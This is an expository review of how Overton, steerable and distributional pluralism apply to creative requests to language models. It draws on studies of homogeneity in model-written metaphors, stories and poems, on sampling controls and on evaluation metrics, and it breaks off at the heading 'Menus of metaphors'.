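# Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism as design targets for creative requests

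## The three kinds of pluralism and the requests they are applied to

Pluralistic alignment is the area of AI research concerned with getting a system to act on human intentions and values when people want different things from it. Because people's values conflict and their tastes differ, a model trained toward one best answer will suit some users better than others. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguished three other aims in *Position*, a roadmap for the field. A language model could present the whole range of reasonable answers (Overton pluralism), answer from a perspective that the user names (steerable pluralism), or give each answer as often as some population of people would give it (distributional pluralism). They mostly had opinions, values and advice in mind. People also ask chatbots for poems, stories, slogans and ideas, and it is not obvious what the three aims mean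 for these requests.

### How a language model produces a text

A language model generates a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This random drawing is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can produce different responses. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an early difference affects the text that follows. If "Time is a" continues with "thief" rather than "river", the rest of the sentence will probably be about stealing.

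Temperature controls how much the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If z<sub>i</sub> is the score of token i, its probability at temperature T is

p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub>/T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>/T).

Suppose that at temperature T = 1 a model gives "river" a probability of 0.80, "thief" 0.15 and "weaver" 0.05. At T = 0.5 these become roughly 0.96, 0.03 and less than 0.01. At T = 2 they become 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. As T approaches zero, the model returns "river" every time. Top-p sampling, another common control, keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, only "river" and "thief" remain, so the model never returns "weaver", however often the user tries again.

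Raising the temperature helps models cover more of the range of human answers, but slightly more of their outputs fall outside it. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, ran five open models on a standard creativity test in which people name unusual uses for common objects. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased the average share of human answers that the models came close to from 21% to 50%, but reduced the share of model outputs near any human answer from 97% to 92%. Some models don't allow this adjustment. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets temperature or top-p to a non-default value returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, so the main way to change the spread of their outputs is to change the wording of the prompt.

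The probabilities come from training, which has two phases. Developers first train the model to predict enormous amounts of existing text, which produces a base model. The training objective, cross-entropy, penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If a fraction q of writers continue a phrase with "river" and the model gives "river" the probability p, the average penalty is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p = q. So, as Sorensen and colleagues point out, this objective pushes a model toward giving each answer in proportion to how often people wrote it. But a base model is awkward to use because, given "Write a metaphor about time", it may well continue with the next question on a homework sheet.

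Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two main parts. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with suitable responses. In learning from human preferences, people judge the model's outputs, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people preferred, often using a reward model that predicts those judgments. This second part does not aim for p = q. If the reward model scores "river" even slightly above "thief", the model gets the best score by writing "river" every time, unless something else in training counteracts this. Sorensen and colleagues hypothesize that post-training can reduce distributional pluralism for this kind of reason, and comparisons of models with opinion surveys give the hypothesis some support.

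### The definitions of 2024

Sorensen and colleagues write x for a query, y for a response and M for the model. They begin by sorting answers. A correct answer is one that somebody can verify conclusively, or that the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with. A reasonable answer has weaker backing, either suggestive but inconclusive evidence or the agreement of a significant part of the population. A developer may add restrictions from above, for instance on grounds of safety. The set of reasonable answers to a query is its Overton window:

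W(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R},

where R is the set of reasonable pairs of query and answer. The name comes from political science, where the Overton window is the range of ideas on public policy that the general public finds acceptable at a given time. A model is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x), in other words if it returns every reasonable answer and no unreasonable one. It may return them as a set, or as a single response that synthesises the set.

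To find an Overton window, researchers could survey people, group the replies by meaning, and poll again on which groups are reasonable, keeping those that reach some minimum level of support. They could then score a model by precision, the share of its answers that fall inside the window, and by recall, the share of the window that it reproduces. Sorensen and colleagues mainly have advice in mind, because models tend to give it confidently and inconsistently, and it sways the people who receive it. They concede that a badly drawn window leads to false balance, and that the approach needs responses long enough to hold several answers.

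For steerable pluralism, the model receives an attribute a along with the query x. The attribute comes from a set A that the model might be asked to reflect, such as a culture, a school of political or philosophical thought, or a particular value. The model is steerably pluralistic with respect to A if, for every a in A, the response M(x, a) faithfully reflects a, meaning that it is consistent with a or follows from it. Human annotators or reward models tuned to the attribute can judge this. Somebody has to decide which attributes to allow, and attributes that are too broad encourage stereotypes, since a model that answers "as a Japanese person" has to represent many different people with a single response.

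The third definition requires a reference population G. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to G if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to provide response y as G is. Sorensen and colleagues call such a model well calibrated to G, where calibration means that the model's probabilities match the population's frequencies. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, write the condition as

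P<sub>M</sub>(y | x, g) ≈ P<sub>H</sub>(y | x, g),

with M for the model, H for the humans and g for the group or context that serves as the reference. They add that P<sub>H</sub> is itself an estimate from a limited number of human observations, so the target is uncertain too. The 2024 paper lists other drawbacks. A calibrated model repeats a common answer often even when the answer is harmful, unless a window of reasonableness filters it. Somebody must choose the population, which is hard for a general assistant with users everywhere. And for many open-ended queries, nobody may have data on how often people give each response.

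### What the definitions leave open for creative work

The 2024 paper mentions creative work only briefly. Sorensen and colleagues list creative production among the places where steering a model to several perspectives can be valuable, and name writing assistance and ideation as tasks that people want to customise. They suggest that distributional pluralism may help in studying culture and in creative domains, but may be unwelcome in a controlled setting such as customer support. They also warn that one model may be unable to satisfy both Overton and distributional pluralism. They don't give a worked example, but suppose 3% of a population would give a certain reasonable answer. An Overton-pluralistic model would include that answer in every response, while a model calibrated to the population would give it in only 3% of responses, so a user would need 99 independent responses for a 95%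 chance of seeing it.

Later work has mostly kept to questions of opinion. Wu and Bodhwani, for example, illustrate all three kinds with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Positions on this question are few and easy to name in advance, so the Overton window and the frequency of each position can be measured. Yang and colleagues argue that plurality in open-ended writing lies instead in the different legitimate ways of carrying out one prompt. Two pieces of Harry Potter fan fiction can differ in plot, style, romantic pairings, or conventions known only to the fan community, and no one can list all these dimensions in advance.

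The word "reasonable" does not transfer directly to creative requests either. There is no evidence for or against a metaphor, and a reader who enjoys one is not agreeing with it. The window therefore has to be the set of acceptable responses, meaning those that do what the request specified and that a fair number of readers would be content to receive. This criterion is looser than the original, and it depends heavily on the choice of readers, since a pun that delights one group can fall outside another group's window.

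Infinity-Chat, a dataset that Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) built from logs of real chatbot conversations for *Artificial Hivemind*, gives the clearest picture of how much real use this concerns. They took 37,426 single-turn English queries to GPT-4, each between 15 and 200 characters long. GPT-4o classified 26,070 of them as open-ended, meaning that they admit many good responses, and 8,817 as closed-ended. The researchers labelled about a hundred queries by hand to develop a taxonomy of 6 broad categories and 17 subcategories, and GPT-4o applied it to the rest. A query could have several labels, so the shares add up to far more than 100%.

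| Category | Share of open-ended queries |
|---|---|
| Creative content | 58.0% |
| Writing in a particular genre | 38.5% |
| Explaining a concept | 23.6% |
| Brainstorming and ideation | 15.2% |
| Personal advice | 4.1% |
| Controversial questions | 2.5% |
| Value-laden questions | 2.3% |

The bottom three rows are close to the cases for which researchers drew up the three kinds of pluralism. The top row is more than ten times as large as any of them, but it uses "creative" broadly. It covers a short poem about a sunset and a joke about electric vehicles, but also an 800-word essay on why 6 is afraid of 7. Some writing requests were classed as closed, such as an email thanking Kathy for her quick reply and confirming her invoice. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels 74.7% of the time. The length limit matters especially for steerable pluralism, because it excludes long prompts in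 which users describe their tastes in detail.

Jiang and colleagues also estimated how large the windows are by asking 86 people how many different reasonable answers each of 100 queries allowed, with three people rating each query. About 35% of the ratings were "more than 20", and 19% were "fewer than 3". For one query, one annotator chose "fewer than 3" and the other two chose "more than 20". Most users would not want to read every answer in an Overton window with over twenty members, and people evidently disagree about how large the window is.

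### One request under three definitions

"Write a metaphor about time" is a useful test case because several research groups have studied it or a close variant. Jiang and colleagues made it their leading example, although Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that the wording behind the original data was "Write a metaphor involving time". For their own study, they gave the "about" version to 15 models, 50 times each, and had a language model label the vehicle in each of the 750 responses, meaning the thing time was compared to. River was by far the most frequent vehicle. Others included a sculptor, a pickpocket, a weaver, a fire, a currency, a train, a glacier and a calligrapher.

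All of these belong in W(x) on any sensible reading, as do many metaphors that no model produced. The size of the window depends on what counts as a different metaphor. Time as a river that carries everyone downstream and time as a river that wears away stone share a vehicle but make different points, so they count as one member if metaphors are sorted by vehicle and two if they are sorted by point. An Overton-pluralistic response would be a list with at least one metaphor of each kind. The other form in the 2024 definition, a single synthesis, works less well here than it does for opinions. A paragraph can report three positions on the death penalty without changing them, but a sentence that makes time a river, a pickpocket and a weaver at once is a fourth metaphor, and probably a poor one. In practice, a combined answer to this request is a menu of metaphors, and 132 of the 750 responses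 took that form.

Under steerable pluralism the user supplies the attribute a, which can be almost anything: bleak, suitable for a retirement card, free of nature imagery, in the manner of the user's own earlier poems. The last example stretches the original definition, whose attributes were mostly cultures, values and schools of thought. It is close to personalization, which Wu and Bodhwani treat as a separate but related field because fitting one person does not show that a model represents a population. The two are hard to separate for creative requests, since the perspective a user wants is very often their own taste. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email in the user's style, for which the model needs either samples of the user's writing or a detailed description of it. Even a clear attribute usually leaves several possible answers. The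 pickpocket metaphor and a candle burning down are both bleak, but a model that answers every request for a bleak metaphor with the pickpocket still satisfies the definition.

Distributional pluralism first requires a choice of G. If G is the adult population of Britain, and 40% of them would write about a river and 5% about a thief, a calibrated model would use each in the same proportion. If G is published poets, the river's share might be much lower. These percentages are invented, because neither group of researchers collected metaphors from people for comparison. Without such data, we cannot tell whether the models' share of rivers is calibrated. River appeared in about four fifths of the responses that Schaeffer and colleagues gathered, which would be exactly right if four fifths of G would also choose it. Even then, people might not want a model to match their first ideas so closely.

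### One response, a set for one user, samples across many users

Judgments about variety also depend on what the judge looks at. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen and colleagues note that some tasks need only one reasonable output, while others benefit more from many, as when a user picks the most interesting of several stories. Sometimes the goal is a distribution with target probabilities.

A single response is the natural unit for checking steerability, because it can be good or bad and can reflect an attribute or miss it. It can't be varied unless it lists several options. A set of responses shown to one user can cover much or little of the Overton window, depending partly on how the set was generated. When a user asks for ten metaphors at once, the model can avoid repeats because the earlier metaphors are in its context. Nothing prevents repeats when the user presses "regenerate" ten times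 and each attempt starts again from the same prompt. If a model picks the river metaphor 80% of the time, the chance that five independent attempts all produce it is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about one in three.

Distributional pluralism is a property of the responses given across many users, which no individual user sees together. If a thousand people each ask for one metaphor and each receives a competent line about a river, each response is acceptable on its own, but together they contain only one idea. If all thousand received the same list of ten metaphors, each would have a real choice and the responses would contain ten ideas, but no user would receive anything that the other 999 did not.

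## What assistants return by default when asked for creative work

An assistant's default responses show how much it would have to change to meet any of the three targets. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups sent the same creative prompts to many models, often repeatedly and without asking for variety, and measured how similar the responses were. They found a great deal of repetition, but it is harder to say how much of it is a fault, because any two answers to the same prompt have something in common.

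### The Artificial Hivemind measurements

Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended queries from Infinity-Chat and collected 50 responses to each from every model they tested. They compared the responses with an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

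cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|).

Identical texts have a similarity score of 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0. Jiang and colleagues averaged the similarity over all pairs of the fifty responses each model gave to a query. The average was above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and query. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the two models. Jiang and colleagues named this repetition within models and similarity between them the Artificial Hivemind.

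They also pooled the responses of 25 models to each query and picked out the 50 that were most alike. On average, these came from about eight models, whereas all 50 would have come from one if every model had its own way of answering. Models' answers varied only slightly more on queries where at least one annotator thought that more than 20 different answers would be reasonable. The average similarity was 0.800 for these queries and 0.837 for the others.

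Newer models do not appear to have changed this. In a reanalysis published in September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues gave 15 mostly newer models the prompt "Write a metaphor about" followed by one of twelve topics. The average similarity within a model was 0.805. They accept the measurement but dispute what it means.

### What a similarity score needs to be compared with

A similarity of 0.8 can only be judged high or low against a baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared it with pairs of responses to different queries, which typically score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that almost anything would score above this baseline. One of the baseline pairs compares a blurb for an invented religion with 100 words on what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Two people answering the same question would share a subject, a language and probably a rough length, and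 each of these raises the score even if they have no ideas in common.

Their alternative baseline is the similarity of two responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor for time. They used responses from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. For each of 15 prompts, they used a language model to label the core ideas of 100 responses. For 50 prompts, they used clustering algorithms to group responses with similar embeddings. Pairs with different labels had a median similarity of 0.70, and pairs from different clusters had a median of 0.72. Most of the gap between 0.1 and 0.8 therefore arises because the responses answer the same prompt.

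| Pairs of responses to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, by language-model label | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, by cluster | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from a run with min-p, a sampling method intended to increase variety, and the figures for ordinary sampling were at least as high. Same-prompt pairs thus pass 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. This excess is much smaller than the original comparison implied, but still considerable. It may also be an underestimate, because the new baseline consists of model responses too. If models share a way of writing about a given topic, their responses will be more similar even when the ideas differ, which hides some of the convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that only human responses could settle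 this.

Similarity scores also detect repeated ideas only roughly. On a typical prompt, a pair of responses that share an idea scores higher than a pair that don't about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across the 15 labelled prompts, the baseline similarity between responses with different ideas ranged from 0.33 to 0.81, so no single threshold can identify convergence on all of them.

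The count of eight models has a similar problem. If the models were completely interchangeable, a random draw of 50 from the 1,250 pooled responses would include about 21.9 of the 25 models on average, since it would miss any given model with a probability of about 0.125 (25 × 0.875 = 21.9). Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody has measured the count for 25 writers who really differ.

Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026 to say that random pairs of responses are not a matched baseline. They first concluded that the remedy had to come from training, but now call decoding (the choice of sampling method) an important part of the solution. They also concede that embedding similarity may miss some creative variation and that they did not study quality.

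### River and the other vehicles

The best-known claim in the original version of *Artificial Hivemind* was that metaphors about time formed two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". The evidence was a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the projection on the responses of the 43 models and found that the two dimensions captured only 18% to 19% of the variance, so the plot leaves out most of the differences between responses. They also tried several clustering methods, which found more than two groups at nearly every setting.

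Labels for each response's vehicle, the thing it compared time to, are easier to interpret because a reader can check them against the text. In the 750 responses Schaeffer and colleagues collected, river appeared in 80.5%, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Each of the other 33 vehicles appeared in at most 6%. In the original study's 2,150 responses, river appeared in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5% and anything to do with weaving in 3.3%. River therefore dominates both sets, followed by a long tail of other vehicles with no sizeable second cluster. In their revision, Jiang and colleagues describe the two groups more cautiously, as visually prominent regions of the projection, but their list of limitations still mentions a river/weaver dichotomy.

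This correction hardly makes the models look more varied. Most of the tail comes from responses that offered a menu of metaphors, and 26 of the 37 vehicles never appeared outside one. Among the 617 responses that committed to a single metaphor, river's share was 85.1%. A convenient summary is the effective number, which is how many equally common options would be as varied as the observed mix. If p<sub>i</sub> is the share of vehicle i, the effective number is

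exp(−Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>).

The effective number of vehicles is 6.2 for all those named in the 750 responses, but only 1.9 for the 617 single metaphors, so a user who receives one metaphor is in effect getting one of fewer than two options. Schaeffer and colleagues counted 49 distinct points about time among the river metaphors, but the pool also contained 18 groups of word-for-word identical responses, mostly short lines about a river.

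Responses about time are also unusually repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the main idea in 100 responses on each of the twelve topics. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the responses about time and 72% of those about change, but only 41% for love, 24% for hope and 23% for nature. A model asked for metaphors about nature still repeats some ideas, but it is much less predictable than the river example suggests.

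### Stories

Researchers can compare models' stories directly with people's, because users of the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts post stories in reply to one another's prompts. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) uses 44 of these prompts, with two human stories for each. Every human story was 200 to 300 words long and had at least 100 upvotes. The two writers for each prompt had posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither was likely to have copied the other. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, each wrote two stories per prompt.

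The researchers then formed triplets of stories written to the same prompt. A judge decided which of two stories had a narrative more similar to the third, the reference. Because all three shared a prompt, similarities imposed by the prompt could not favour either candidate. If people and models told equally varied stories of the same kinds, the judge would choose a human story over a model's story half the time.

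Two people judged each of 100 triplets and agreed on 86. When the reference came from one model and the candidates from another model and a person, they chose the model's story as the closer match 91% of the time. Even when the reference was by a person, they chose the model's story over the other human one in 73% of judgments, though this covers only 11 triplets. To extend the comparison to 53,240 triplets, Thennal D K and Hatzel had GPT-5 break each story down into themes, actions and outcomes, then compared embeddings of these parts, a method that agreed with the human judges 82% of the time. When the reference was by a model, a human candidate won only 9.2% to 16.8% of the time, depending on the model, while a second story by the same model usually won 80% to 90% of the time. When the reference was by a person, the other human story won only 30.8% of the time.

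Human stories were usually closer to a model's story than to another person's, as we would expect if models write something near the average of what people write. Suppose human stories were spread evenly around a circle, with all the model stories at its centre. Two random points on the circle are closer to each other than to the centre only a third of the time, which is not far from the observed 30.8%. Thennal D K and Hatzel interpret their results for the leading models in roughly this way. Stories from three versions of a small model, OLMo 3 7B, instead resembled one another but not the human ones, and in a separate comparison, GPT-5 chose the second human story over theirs half the time.

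The within-model figures warrant some caution because the two human stories had different authors, while both stories from a model came, in a sense, from one author. Nobody asked a person to answer the same prompt twice. The comparisons between different models avoid this objection and still show models clustering together. The sample is also limited to short, popular stories by amateurs in one forum.

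Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, worked with far more stories but had no human comparison. The data were 51,240 stories that five models had written to 10,248 shared prompts, coded for 213 features of plot, character, chronology and so on. For each prompt, Sedaghat Payam compared the distance between two models' stories with their distance when the second model was answering a similar but different prompt. The resulting index is

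RCI = (D<sub>matched</sub> − D<sub>same</sub>) / D<sub>matched</sub>,

where D<sub>same</sub> is the average distance for one prompt and D<sub>matched</sub> the average distance for similar prompts. The index was 0.409, meaning that stories written to the same prompt were about 41% closer.

This number alone is weak evidence of whether models are repetitive. A prompt that specifies a betrayal and a reunion will make any two writers' work more alike, so the index would be positive for people as well. Sedaghat Payam tried to correct for this by leaving out the features most closely related to each prompt, which barely changed the result (0.406). But the procedure removed only about two of the 213 features per prompt, and the automatic method for choosing them was right 62% of the time in borderline cases. The study shows that models respond alike to the details of a prompt, which is partly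 what users want from them.

The narrowness also appears to depend on how detailed the prompt is. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes an experiment in which models imitated prize-nominated fiction. The texts had an average similarity of 0.682 with a basic prompt and 0.580 with more complex prompts that gave the model an invented author's biography. The researchers found more variety, on average, among AI texts than among human texts of the same genre, although the two groups did not fully overlap. With a basic prompt, newer models were not notably better than older ones.

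### Poems

For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated about 1.13 million English poems with 16 open-weight models. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects, had models write a plain request for each combination, and kept the sampling settings fixed. They examined words and rhymes, rather than embeddings, for mode collapse, the concentration of a model's outputs on one or a few of the many valid responses.

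The word "light" appeared in more than 40% of every model's poems, whatever mix of subjects the prompts asked for. Other words were characteristic of particular model families, such as "plea" in Google's Gemma models and "oh" in Mistral's Ministral models. Haiku resembled one another much more than couplets did. Models often added titles without being asked, and these repeated as well. Eleven models used the title "The Weight of Light", 1,219 times in all, and fourteen used "The Weaver's Thread".

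Rhymes were similarly concentrated. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up between 30.7% and 49.8% of all the rhymes a model used, depending on the model. The figure for a small collection of human poems was 11.87%, but the difference in size makes this comparison unreliable. A larger collection contains more rare pairs, so its top 1% includes more pairs and tends to cover more of the rhymes. A collection of a million human poems would probably have a figure above 11.87% too.

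Yet even very small models rhymed thousands of different words somewhere in the collection, which is why Matthews and Hamilton call them lazy rather than incapable. They also report that variety approached human levels for especially rare or unusual prompts. This is useful to someone who wants an unusual poem, but not to someone who types "write me a poem about the sea" and takes the first result, because that person will almost never see a rhyme that turns up once in ten thousand poems.

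### The missing human answers

The concentration is well established. It appears in the labels of time metaphors from two separate pools of models, in human judgments of stories, and in simple word counts from poems. There is also fair evidence that models' stories vary less than people's, at least for plain requests based on one forum's prompts. There is no such evidence for the time metaphor, the most famous example, because no one has published a matching set of human answers.

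Schaeffer and colleagues note that comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus. People asked for a metaphor might well choose it most of the time, just as most would finish the phrase "as busy as a" in the same way. Models' frequent use of the river may therefore reflect a human habit rather than a collapse in variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts through a crowdsourcing service, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Some researchers have compared models with people on other creative tasks, such as naming unusual uses for objects.

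Research has not settled where the habit comes from either. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) repeated the 100-query measurement on two families of open models at successive stages of post-training. Responses were already very similar after instruction tuning, and the later stages, including training on ranked answers, added only a little. They then trained a base model on about a thousand ordinary instructions and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned time or used a river. The model still favoured the river when asked about time. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich did not lead the model to use that comparison, and 48% of its responses were about a river. The model took up the sandwich only when the training data included five to seven copies of the example. Fortier and colleagues conclude that the preference is already latent in the base model,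 and that instruction tuning reveals and strengthens it.

Base models learn from mostly human text, but that may not fully explain the river's dominance. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that how often a vehicle occurs in the training text does not by itself predict which vehicle a model will settle on. A vehicle's frequency in books and web pages also does not measure how often people would choose it if asked for a metaphor.

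## Presenting a spread of answers

If most responses to a request for a metaphor about time compare it to a river, an obvious remedy is to give each user several metaphors. This is Overton pluralism applied to creative work. To do this, a developer has to define the window of acceptable responses, select from it, and decide how to present the selection. Researchers have worked out these steps for opinions, but not all of them apply to poems.

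### Defining the window and selecting from it

Sorensen and colleagues require a model to return every answer in the window. A model can do this when the answers are three positions on car-free streets, but not when they are poems. Suppose a poet can think of one equally good alternative for each of a sonnet's 14 lines, and every combination reads well. The window then contains at least 2<sup>14</sup> = 16,384 versions of that one sonnet, which would take more than eleven days to read at one a minute without stopping.

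Few readers would want two sonnets that differ in a single line, so a model can leave out most of the window without much loss. A workable target is a list of k responses in which every acceptable kind of response has a near representative. In symbols, the model chooses a set S of k members of W(x) such that every y in W(x) has some s in S with

d(y, s) ≤ r,

where d measures how different two responses are and r is the largest difference that a user would overlook. One sonnet might then stand for all 16,384.

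Choosing d is the difficult part. If metaphors about time can compare it to eight things, in three tones and two lengths, there are 48 kinds, and a list of five can include at most five of them. A developer therefore has to decide which differences matter for a given request. For a eulogy, the list might vary the image and keep the tone constant. No short list will be representative in every respect, because nobody can name all the dimensions of a piece of writing in advance.

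To evaluate such a list, Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring coverage and validity together. These correspond to the recall and precision that Sorensen and colleagues proposed, but they use a reference set of answers that people support instead of the full Overton window. Suppose the reference set contains eight kinds of metaphor, and six of the ten answers on a model's list each match a different kind. Coverage is then six out of eight, or 0.75, and validity is six out of ten, or 0.6. Coverage alone would reward a model for producing longer lists, even if they included bad answers. Evaluators also need to remove paraphrases before scoring, so that repetition doesn't change a model's score.

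Validity in this sense works poorly for creative requests because it counts a metaphor that nobody in the sample thought of as an error, even though that metaphor may be the best one on the list. The measure is better suited to opinions, since there is reason to doubt that an opinion belongs in the window if nobody in a large sample holds it. For creative requests, people would have to judge validity by reading the responses, and the reference set could only be used to measure coverage.

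### Why finished works need a set

As with metaphors about time, synthesising the Overton window into a single response does not work for poems. If the model summarises one poem that treats the sea as a grave and another that treats it as a playground, the reader gets neither poem. Merging the two into a third poem still doesn't give the bleak one to a reader who wanted it.

A single poem can treat its subject in several ways, as Wallace Stevens's "Thirteen Ways of Looking at a Blackbird" does. But such a poem is close to a set of short poems under one title, and Stevens's thirteen parts still share a style.

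Summaries are still useful earlier, when the user wants ideas. One paragraph can describe five plots for a ghost story without damaging any of them, and the user can pick one for the model to write instead of comparing five finished stories. A user who wants several finished stories needs a separate response for each.

### Popularity as an entry test

Sorensen and colleagues suggest including an answer in the Overton window if it reaches a minimum level of support. Schaeffer and colleagues' counts of the vehicles used in metaphors about time illustrate how such a threshold would work, but because the counts come from models, they don't show what people would accept.

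| Pool of responses | Vehicles with at least 5% | Vehicles with at least 2% |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 responses from 15 models | 5 | 11 |
| The 617 that gave a single metaphor | 2 | 4 |
| The 2,150 responses from the original study | 1 | 10 |

In the first row, the 5% threshold admits river, sculptor, pickpocket, weaver and fire. Lowering it to 2% adds currency, train, glacier, calligrapher, tide and candle. Nothing about metaphors makes either threshold more correct.

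The result also depends on how the responses were gathered and sorted. Fire passes the 5% threshold even though no response used it as the only metaphor or put it first in a list. In the original study's pool, one model answered with long brainstorming lists. Its 50 responses make up 2.3% of that pool, so this model alone could bring a vehicle above the 2% threshold. The calligrapher fails at 5% but would pass if the researchers had grouped it with the sculptor and the weaver as craftspeople.

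A more basic problem is that these shares measure how often an answer comes up, not whether people find it reasonable. The procedure that Sorensen and colleagues describe includes a second poll to check this. Perhaps only 1% of people would think of comparing time to a glacier, but 90% would be happy to read it. A survey for creative work should therefore ask people what they would accept as readers, as well as what they would write.

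Even with the right survey, popularity is a questionable test for art. For opinions, a popularity threshold helps prevent false balance, where a fringe view gains credibility by appearing beside a well-supported one. Putting a rare metaphor beside a common one doesn't mislead anyone, so the remaining reason for a threshold is to keep out bad work, and popularity is only sometimes a good proxy for quality. It is a reasonable one for a retirement card that forty colleagues will sign, but much less so for a literary magazine, where the threshold would exclude a poem that 2% of readers adore and the rest dislike, yet admit a forgettable one.

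A better rule might admit any response that meets the request and is rated highly by some identifiable group of readers, even a small one. Wu and Bodhwani describe a similar approach for opinions, with a separate reference set for each group, but they found no study that had tried it. All four Overton studies among the 29 papers they classified used one undivided population.

### Do longer answers make up for lost variety?

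Post-training makes a model's responses more alike, but this may matter less if each response contains more. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that a post-trained model puts into one long answer much of the useful content that a base model would spread over several samples.

They tested this on two sets of questions. The first contained 434 short yes-or-no questions on controversial topics, which often deserve the answer "it depends". The second contained 50 open-ended questions, mostly broad queries and requests for suggestions or advice. They mainly compared the base version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat, the assistant made from it. In a third condition, they gave the base model an instruction and a few example answers, without further training.

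For each question, Lake and colleagues drew five responses per model, reduced each one to its set of distinct word stems, and calculated the average Jaccard similarity over all pairs:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The overlap between two responses is the number of stems they share divided by the number that appear in either. GPT-4 rated helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Questions and model | Self-similarity | Helpfulness | Length relative to base |
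|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial: base | 0.17 | 2.21 | 1 |
| Controversial: base with examples | 0.23 | 4.00 | 5.5 |
| Controversial: chat | 0.36 | 4.78 | 11.1 |
| Open-ended: base | 0.11 | 3.08 | 1 |
| Open-ended: base with examples | 0.24 | 4.34 | 1.8 |
| Open-ended: chat | 0.34 | 4.94 | 3.7 |

Self-similarity doubled on the first set and tripled on the second, while the responses became far longer. The added length may have caused part of the rise in similarity. If each response used a random fraction p of the words relevant to a topic, the Jaccard similarity of two responses would be about p/(2 − p), which rises with p. But length can't explain the whole rise, because GPT-3.5 Turbo had a self-similarity of 0.45 on the controversial questions with responses about a quarter as long as those of Llama 2 Chat.

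To find out what users lost, Lake and colleagues compared base responses with a chat response to the same question. They measured how many words the two shared and asked GPT-4 how much of the base response's information the chat response covered. Base responses with a lot of uncovered content tended to be unhelpful, such as a block of computer data. The chat response covered most of what the helpful base responses contained.

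They then had GPT-4 sort responses to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no. The chat model answered "both" much more often, and its five responses to a question agreed with one another more often. It therefore gained Overton pluralism but lost distributional pluralism. A user sees more sides in a single response but learns less by asking again.

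Lake and colleagues conclude that the apparent loss of diversity is largely quality control (the model stops producing useless responses) and aggregation (it combines the useful ones). They also found that, given suitable examples and hints about content, the base model could write responses that resembled the chat model's nearly as closely as the chat model's responses resembled one another. On the open-ended questions, the best of five attempts reached a similarity of 0.33 with a chat response, compared with 0.34 between chat responses. The base model could therefore already answer in the assistant's style.

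This is good evidence about small models answering questions, although GPT-4 supplied many of the judgments. It doesn't show whether the same is true of poems, because Lake and colleagues mainly excluded coding, summarising, and writing or rewriting documents when they selected the open-ended questions. More importantly, aggregation works because one answer can combine information from several others. For example, an answer about time management can include the advice from five shorter answers, whereas writing a longer poem doesn't combine five shorter ones in this way.

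Quality control is also harder to recognise in creative work. A block of data is a useless reply to a question about dinosaurs, so few people would object to losing it. A strange poem might be a failure or the most interesting one in the batch, and a helpfulness rating may not show which. A test on poems would need readers to judge whether anything good was lost among the poems that the base model wrote but the assistant no longer writes.

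### Menus of metaphors

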